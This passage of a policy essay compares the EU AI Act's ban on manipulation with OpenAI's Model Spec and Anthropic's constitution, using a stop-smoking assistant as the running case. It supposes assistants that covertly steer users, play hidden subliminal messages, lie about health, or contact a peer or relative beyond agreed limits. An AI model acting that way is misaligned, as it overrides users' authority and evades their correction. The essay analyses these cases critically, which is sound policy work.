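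Regulators will normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group. The Commission allows them to look at particular people instead when a system tailors its influence so closely that the average effect is a poor guide. This is sensible, because the messages one user gets may be bad for her even if they would be harmless to most people. But condition 4 still requires a regulator to show that months of shame were reasonably likely to do her significant psychological harm, which the Commission admits is difficult to measure.

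All of this is only the Commission's interpretation. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding, and the Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means. The ban took effect in February 2025 and the penalties followed on August 2, according to *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Nobody seems to have tested the stop-smoking example in court.

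### What AI companies tell their own models

AI companies also write rules for their models, and these can be stricter than the law. In the October 2025 version of its rules, called the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promises not to allow the use of its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy," and it makes no exception for manipulation that helps people.

The more detailed rules forbid a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own." OpenAI's examples of steering include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and emphasizing some viewpoints while leaving out others. These count as steering even if they don't harm the user. A model also may not adopt goals that nobody gave it, even good ones. OpenAI wants its models to consider the benefit of humanity when they interpret the rules, but never to act directly to benefit humanity unless explicitly told to.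 So if a user asks for help with a spreadsheet and mentions that she is on a cigarette break, the model shouldn't start quietly trying to get her to quit smoking.

When a model carries out a task for someone, it must also stay within the limits they have agreed on, even if going further "seems to be in the user's best interest." OpenAI gives the example of a user who is having trouble with a peer. The model can suggest ways to approach the peer, but it must never message the peer to sort things out.

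OpenAI is wary of paternalism in smaller matters too. Its model should help a user think through whether to break up with someone without giving a verdict, and should write a business plan for a tobacco company without lecturing the user. It may push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a separate set of principles that gives users aged 13 to 17 more protection.

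These rules leave a gap for health campaigns, because the agenda may belong to the developer who builds a product on the model. When researchers told GPT-4o to persuade parents to accept the HPV vaccine, the model was following their agenda. The Model Spec lets developers override its default of presenting things objectively. The promise about manipulation would still apply, but OpenAI doesn't define manipulation precisely enough to settle whether a chatbot breaks that promise by leaving out the risk of fainting.

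OpenAI is much firmer about politics. Its models must not help anyone manipulate the political views of a particular person or group, and developers cannot override this rule. OpenAI gives the example of a 41-year-old father who says he is thinking of voting for one candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him relevant information and general arguments, but not tailor its persuasion to him. Otherwise, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. OpenAI has no similar rule for health, though a parent's decision about a vaccine is also worth protecting.

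OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site." But a model trained to benefit users could learn to do so by methods they would dislike. The rules against steering are supposed to prevent that. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec and that training can accidentally teach them to break it.

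OpenAI's rules are stricter on AI companions than the AI Act's ban. The Commission would allow a companion whose humanlike design keeps users more engaged, as long as serious harm and unhealthy dependence are unlikely. OpenAI tells its models not to escalate emotional closeness on their own initiative or form any relationship that undermines a user's desire for human company. If a model initiated more closeness with a lonely man who enjoyed it and came to no serious harm, it would break OpenAI's rules but not the AI Act's ban.

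Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models limits the methods of influence more directly. Claude may change people's minds with evidence and sound arguments, and may appeal to their emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It must not exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The subliminal stop-smoking chatbot would very likely fail that check, no matter how many people it helped. But the check depends on what the influencer is comfortable disclosing, so a shameless persuader would pass it. It is safer to ask the person being influenced.

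Anthropic also wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. It accepts users relying on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. This is close to an endorsement test, though here too Claude has to guess what the user would endorse.

### Two kinds of rule

The AI Act bans manipulation only when it is likely to harm someone, so it permits manipulation that helps. Anthropic's rule and most of OpenAI's are based on autonomy instead. They forbid techniques that get around people's judgment without their permission, even if those people end up better off.

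Suppose 100,000 smokers use a quitting app, and 6,000 would quit if it used only open methods, but 8,000 would if it also used a hidden technique. A harm-based rule would permit the technique, so 2,000 more people would quit.

An autonomy-based rule forbids the company to hide the technique but lets the company offer it openly. If 70,000 users accept, and the technique works just as well on people who know about it, 1,400 of the extra 2,000 will still quit. The two rules then differ only over the other 600, who would have quit if the company had used the technique secretly but who refuse it when asked. If the technique works only in secret, the rules differ over all 2,000.

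Smoking kills a large share of the people who keep doing it, so even 600 is a serious loss. A defender of the harm-based rule can ask what these people would have to complain about, since they would be healthier and many would be glad. It also seems callous to let someone die of lung cancer out of respect for her decision-making when nicotine has already interfered with it.

But some of the 600 would have grounds to complain, because they said no. The harm-based rule also relies heavily on whoever judges what is good for people. The maker of the wellbeing chatbot thought it was promoting health too. If a chatbot openly tells a user to skip her rest days, she can doubt the advice or ask her doctor, but if it influences her in ways she can't perceive, neither she nor anyone she might have asked can correct its mistakes. A regulator may learn of them only after people have been hurt.

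It is hard to tell when someone has broken an autonomy-based rule. A regulator can count heart attacks, but it is harder to judge a chatbot's warm tone or the order in which it raises topics, which also influence people, who may or may not mind. It can therefore make sense to have both harm-based and autonomy-based rules. A law that carries a €35 million fine needs a fairly clear trigger, and significant harm is clearer than lost autonomy. A company writing instructions for its own model can be stricter, because being too strict usually just makes an answer less persuasive.

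### A smoker who asks for whatever works

Suppose a 52-year-old woman named Marta has tried to quit smoking five times. She tells an AI assistant that she wants to stop for good and asks it to do whatever works. Here is how the two kinds of rule would treat some methods the assistant might try.

| What the assistant does | Harm-based rule | Autonomy-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reminds her every evening of her own reasons for quitting | Permits | Permits |
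| Tells her bluntly, with correct figures, how likely smoking is to kill her | Permits | Permits |
| Plays masked messages under its voice without telling her | Permits | Forbids |
| Plays the same messages after explaining them and getting her agreement | Permits | Permits |
| Tells her, falsely, that her cough sounds like cancer | Permits only if serious distress or other significant harm is unlikely | Forbids |
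| Messages her daughter and asks her to plead with Marta | Permits if significant harm is unlikely | Forbids unless Marta agrees |

How the autonomy-based rule applies depends largely on what Marta meant. Unlike most users of health apps, she has said something about methods as well as the goal, but she was probably asking the assistant to be persistent and not too polite. The assistant can find out by asking her, which takes a minute.

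Marta might reply that she meant "whatever works" literally, and that the assistant should lie to her if lying helps. OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that a user can override only with an explicit instruction, such as "lie to me." "Whatever works" is hardly explicit enough. Marta can't agree to a particular lie and still believe it, but she can agree to lies in general, much as employees can agree to security drills without knowing which email will be fake. But if she later develops a cough that does need a doctor, and the assistant tells her so, she will have good reason to think it is just trying to scare her off cigarettes again.

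If Marta understands all this and still wants to be tricked, an autonomy-based rule against it starts to look paternalistic itself. Such a rule could protect people's reasoning, which would forbid the trick whatever she wants, or it could protect their authority over their own minds, which would let her decide. The Commission's language course fits the second version, which seems better for hidden sounds that only make cigarettes less appealing. The second version is less attractive for false medical claims, because those could lead her to make bad decisions about other things, such as canceling a trip or paying for a scan.

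A good assistant could therefore give Marta a short list of methods, including the blunt and the strange ones, and let her cross off any she doesn't want. She might still tell it to stop at eleven at night, when she badly wants a cigarette. Under OpenAI's rules, a user's later instruction normally replaces an earlier one, so the assistant should stop. Marta could have told it that morning to ignore such a request, as some smokers would. But an assistant needs very clear permission to keep pressing someone who is telling it to stop, and if giving in turns out to be a mistake, she can try again to quit the next day.
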